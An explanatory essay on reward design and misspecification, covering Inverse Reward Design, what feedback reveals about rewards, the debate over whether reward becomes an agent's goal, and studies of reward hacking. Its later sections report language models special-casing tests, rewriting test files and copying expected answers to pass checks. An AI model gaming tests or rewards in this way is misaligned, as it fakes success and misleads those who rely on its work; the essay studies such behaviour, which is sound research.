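*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. A designer chooses a reward because it leads to good behaviour in the environments she has in mind, so her choice is strong evidence about what she wants in those environments but weak evidence about anything they lacked. This reverses the optimal reward problem of Singh and colleagues, which starts from the designer's goal and searches for the best reward for a limited agent. Here the agent starts from the reward and infers the goal of a fallible designer.

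If U is a possible intent and R the written reward, the assumption is

P(designer writes R | intent is U) ∝ exp(β × U(R))

where U(R) is the average score, under U, of the behaviour that R produces in the training environment. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible intent.

Suppose a robot can reach a target by a dirt path of six squares or a grass shortcut of four. The designer considers two rewards and chooses the one with the larger penalty for grass. It subtracts 1 for each dirt square and 3 for each grass square, so the robot takes the path. The other subtracts 1 for every square, which would send the robot over the grass.

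If she minds grass that much, the path scores −6 by her standards and the short cut −12. At β = 1, she would write this reward with probability 99.8%. If she doesn't mind grass, the path still scores −6 but the short cut scores −4, and the probability is only 12%. A robot that started with even odds should now be about 89% sure that she minds.

The robot then goes to work at a site with lava, which counts as zero because her reward doesn't mention it. There was no lava in training, so its value made no difference to behaviour there, and the probabilities the robot assigns to the possible values don't change. Suppose it assigns equal probability to −10, 0 and +10 per square. It can cross two squares of lava or go around over eight squares of dirt.

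| Value of a lava square | Cross the lava | Go round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −20 | −8 |
| 0 | 0 | −8 |
| +10 | 20 | −8 |
| Average of the three | 0 | −8 |
| Worst of the three | −20 | −8 |

A robot crosses the lava if it takes the reward literally or averages over the possible true rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make their robot plan for the worst case.

The choice of zero point can change what a worst-case planner does, though it makes no difference to an ordinary maximiser. Suppose option A beats option B by 2 under one possible intent and loses by 1 under another. If B counts as zero, A's worst score is −1 and the robot picks B. If A counts as zero, B's worst score is −2 and the robot picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three zero points, and the average of what the robot encountered in training worked best. They think this was because the training and test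 maps were so similar.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps called Lavaland, with no lava in training and 5% lava afterwards. In the harder versions, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label, and it had no lava detector. Robots that inferred the designer's intent entered lava less often than those that took the reward literally. All methods did worse when the reward depended on a program that sorted squares into dirt, grass and target, because the program could mistake lava for the target. In another version, two sensors agreed on every square in training, but afterwards one registered lava as the target while the other registered it as grass. Training hadn't shown which sensor the designer meant to rely on, so the robot headed for a target that both sensors identified.

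The designers in these experiments are simulated, and the maps are small. The model also treats a designer's errors as independent, so it can't represent someone who keeps making the same mistake. And a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask the designer further questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) collects more evidence by having the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combining them. The robot in the example would learn most of what it needs to know from a reward written for one map with lava.

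The set of possible intents has to include something close to the real one. But as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out, the intents don't have to take the same form as the rewards the designer can write.

In this model, a written reward matters only through the behaviour it produces in training, so the agent doesn't need to know which parts of it are shaping. An exact potential-based bonus doesn't change the best behaviour, so it doesn't change a well-trained agent's conclusions either. If the simulator contained no unsteady pedestrians, the car could infer little from the engineer's penalty for changing lanes about what to do near one. But a bonus that fails in training can mislead the agent. If the cyclist assumed that a competent designer had chosen the plain bonus of 3, it would conclude that she wanted the endless loops.

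### What feedback can reveal

A trainer can also show what she wants by demonstrating a task or by comparing examples of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues work out what would remain unknown about her reward even with unlimited data of each kind. If she would give the same feedback under two different rewards, no amount of that feedback can distinguish them.

| Feedback | Rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping |
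|---|---|
| Demonstrations in which costly mistakes are rarer | Indistinguishable |
| The exact return of every complete episode | Indistinguishable if the potential is zero in all starting states |
| Comparisons of complete episodes | Indistinguishable if the potential is the same in all starting states |
| Comparisons of clips of any length | Distinguishable |

In both kinds of comparison in the table, the trainer makes random errors, which become rarer as the difference in return grows. Potentials that run from −9 at the cyclist's start to 0 at the goal add 9 to the return of every complete ride from the first square, so the difference in return between any two rides stays the same. A clip of a single move is more informative. From the second square, moving forward and moving back both earn −1 under the task reward, so a trainer who judged by it would pick each half the time. Under the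 shaped reward, the moves earn 2 and −4, so a trainer who judged by that reward would pick the forward move 99.8% of the time.

This works only if she judges what happens inside the clip. If she also considers where it leads, the program may treat means as ends, as Marklund and colleagues showed.

By the invariance theorem, not knowing the potential is harmless if the agent finds the best policy. It can matter if training stops early or the agent uses a different discount factor. It also matters if someone uses the learned reward to infer what the trainer values, because a high reward for a step may come entirely from the potential.

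Perfectly consistent comparisons reveal less than comparisons with errors. Skalse and colleagues use the same link between scores and choices as the usual RLHF loss, so the error rate indicates how much the returns differ. A trainer who never errs reveals only the order of the returns. Three outcomes worth 10, 6 and 0 have the same order as three worth 10, 3 and 0. But an even chance of the best or worst outcome is worth 5, which is worse than a middle outcome worth 6 and better than one worth 3. When outcomes depend on chance, error-free comparisons may therefore not determine the best policy.

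A more serious ambiguity appears when the environment changes. Suppose a driver's demonstrations imply that crossing a bridge is worth 4 on average, and the bridge is icy half the time. The reward could be 8 when it is dry and 0 when it is icy, or 108 and −100. These rewards are equivalent in training, but on a bridge that is always icy, crossing is worth 0 under the first and −100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that demonstrations place no limit on the average reward the program may have learned for an action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment. Potentials don't cause this problem, since they cancel in the new environment too.

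Demonstrations from several environments can narrow the possibilities. But the theorems assume unlimited data from people whose mistakes exactly fit the program's model of human error. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes are unlikely to fit it exactly.

### Whether the reward becomes the goal

Knox and Stone distinguished what a trainer wants from what the learning algorithm maximises. Even if a designer finds a reward that matches her intent exactly, the trained agent may pursue something else.

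Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that, in policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, a reward changes an agent's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. If somebody presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it could press the button itself, but its training hasn't strengthened choices made to get the button pressed. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without getting the reward, and he doesn't expect training to produce one by default.

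Some theorems guarantee convergence to the best policy for a reward, but they require the agent to try everything. A person who has never taken an addictive drug hasn't learned to want it, however rewarding it would be. Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for high reward. If the goal in training is always the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. An agent that learned to seek red objects would earn full reward until the goal changed colour. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues something that coincided with the reward in training but no longer does.

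In a footnote, Turner calls reward shaping the most prominent counterexample to the assumption that designers reward what they ultimately value. Someone who rewards a robot for reaching towards a cup doesn't care about reaching for its own sake. In his view, the task reward is also a means of building behaviour.

Paul Christiano replied that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour that behaviour over time. He thought limited exploration could lead an agent to value the task instead, but only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a system trained on human feedback, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer people will rate highest. If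 honest answers average a rating of 0.80 and answers chosen for their rating average 0.82, training favours answers chosen for their rating on every question.

Steven Byrnes took a position between them. He argued that reward and task completion may be closely correlated in the first examples an agent meets, so the agent could come to want either or both. Other influences on training, such as a bias toward simpler policies, might outweigh a small difference in reward. He preferred a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. In his view, the specified reward has a large influence on the agent's motivation but doesn't fully determine it.

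Part of the dispute is about which kind of agent is being discussed. *Two Notions of a Goal* distinguishes the target states that an agent steers towards from the success metric that training uses to change the agent. If an agent stops learning at deployment, only the steering continues. VI-TAMER plans with its model of approval at every step, so a positive circuit in that model directly determines where it goes. Turner's argument has little force for VI-TAMER and applies better to a network that contains no explicit copy of the reward. However, a language model may have been trained on a lot of text about rewards before its reinforcement learning begins, and Turner wrote that he had not yet analysed that case.

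Many imperfect policies can earn nearly as much in training as the best one but behave differently elsewhere. When a designer folds a bonus into the reward, the invariance theorem doesn't determine which of these policies the agent learns. Improving the reward doesn't always help either. If the engineer adds a penalty for every close pass that the car's sensors register, a car that keeps away from all cyclists will earn exactly the same reward as one that keeps away only from cyclists its sensors can detect.

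### A prompt that left its mark

A signal that never enters the reward can also affect what a system learns. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case. In the prompt, they urged the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it special-cased 28% of the time.

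The researchers then removed every special-cased answer, checking by program and by hand, and trained the model on the remaining 146 honest ones. They left the sentence that had encouraged special-casing out of the training data. The trained model special-cased more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the sentence in the training data, the rate fell.

The reasoning that came before the honest answers probably explains this. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them, so the training rewarded a habit of thinking about the tests along with the honest answers. The prompt resembles the adviser in action biasing because some of its influence remained after it was removed.

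This doesn't show that such influences always last. The same training reduced special-casing in two other models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already did it often, though training with the original prompt reduced it more. The model also learned from a fixed set of examples, with no later stage in which a task reward could correct it, as it would a Q-learning agent. Because the training text included the reasoning, the model was directly learning to write such passages. Several readers suggested training on the answers alone, which would separate this effect from any less visible one, but the published results don't include that test.

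### What models learn from rewarded exploits

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the reward itself is flawed. A language model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it writes its answer into a program file. The reward depends on passing a test in a second file, but the model can edit both files, so it can also change the target or make the test accept anything. A separate program checks the arithmetic, but the researchers used it only to measure the results.

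They first had a stronger model, o4-mini, produce about 16,000 solutions, and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples were exploits, because o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They trained smaller models on these examples and then with reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

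| Before reinforcement learning | Exploits afterwards |
|---|---|
| No training on examples | Did not learn to exploit |
| Training on examples with 1.2% exploits | 96.3% |
| Training on the same examples without the exploits | Near zero |

The loophole earned the same reward in all three cases, so the reward alone doesn't explain the difference. The difference came from whether the model already had some tendency to take the exploit, which the reward could then strengthen. This fits Turner's emphasis on exploration and Christiano's expectation that training will favour whatever earns more reward, at least once the model has found it. However, the starting point isn't decisive for every model. Two of the eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning discovered exploits on their own, and Llama3.1-8B hardly used them even after training on the contaminated examples.

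The training also made models cheat more on other tasks. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval and showed them some of the tests. Among the solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after training on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models cheated on these problems by copying expected answers into their programs, whereas in the original task they rewrote the test. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit the reward, not just one technique.

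Another language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human judges was only moderate to substantial. A general disposition to exploit also differs from a desire for reward. A model might copy the expected answers because it aims to pass tests, because it aims for reward, or because it has picked up a habit of taking shortcuts. Telling these explanations apart would require situations in which they predict different choices.

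Khalifa and colleagues also tried reducing the reward for an exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. A failed test earns 0, so a model that can't solve a problem still gains by cheating. Exploits nevertheless fell below 20% in training, and larger penalties cut the cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Removing the exploits from the examples beforehand worked better and led to the highest rate of correct solutions, about 78%.

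Both remedies require someone to recognise an exploit. That is easy in this task, because every exploit involves editing the given numbers, the target or the test, and a program can check the arithmetic exactly. For an essay or a conversation, the check would be another approximation of what the trainer wants.
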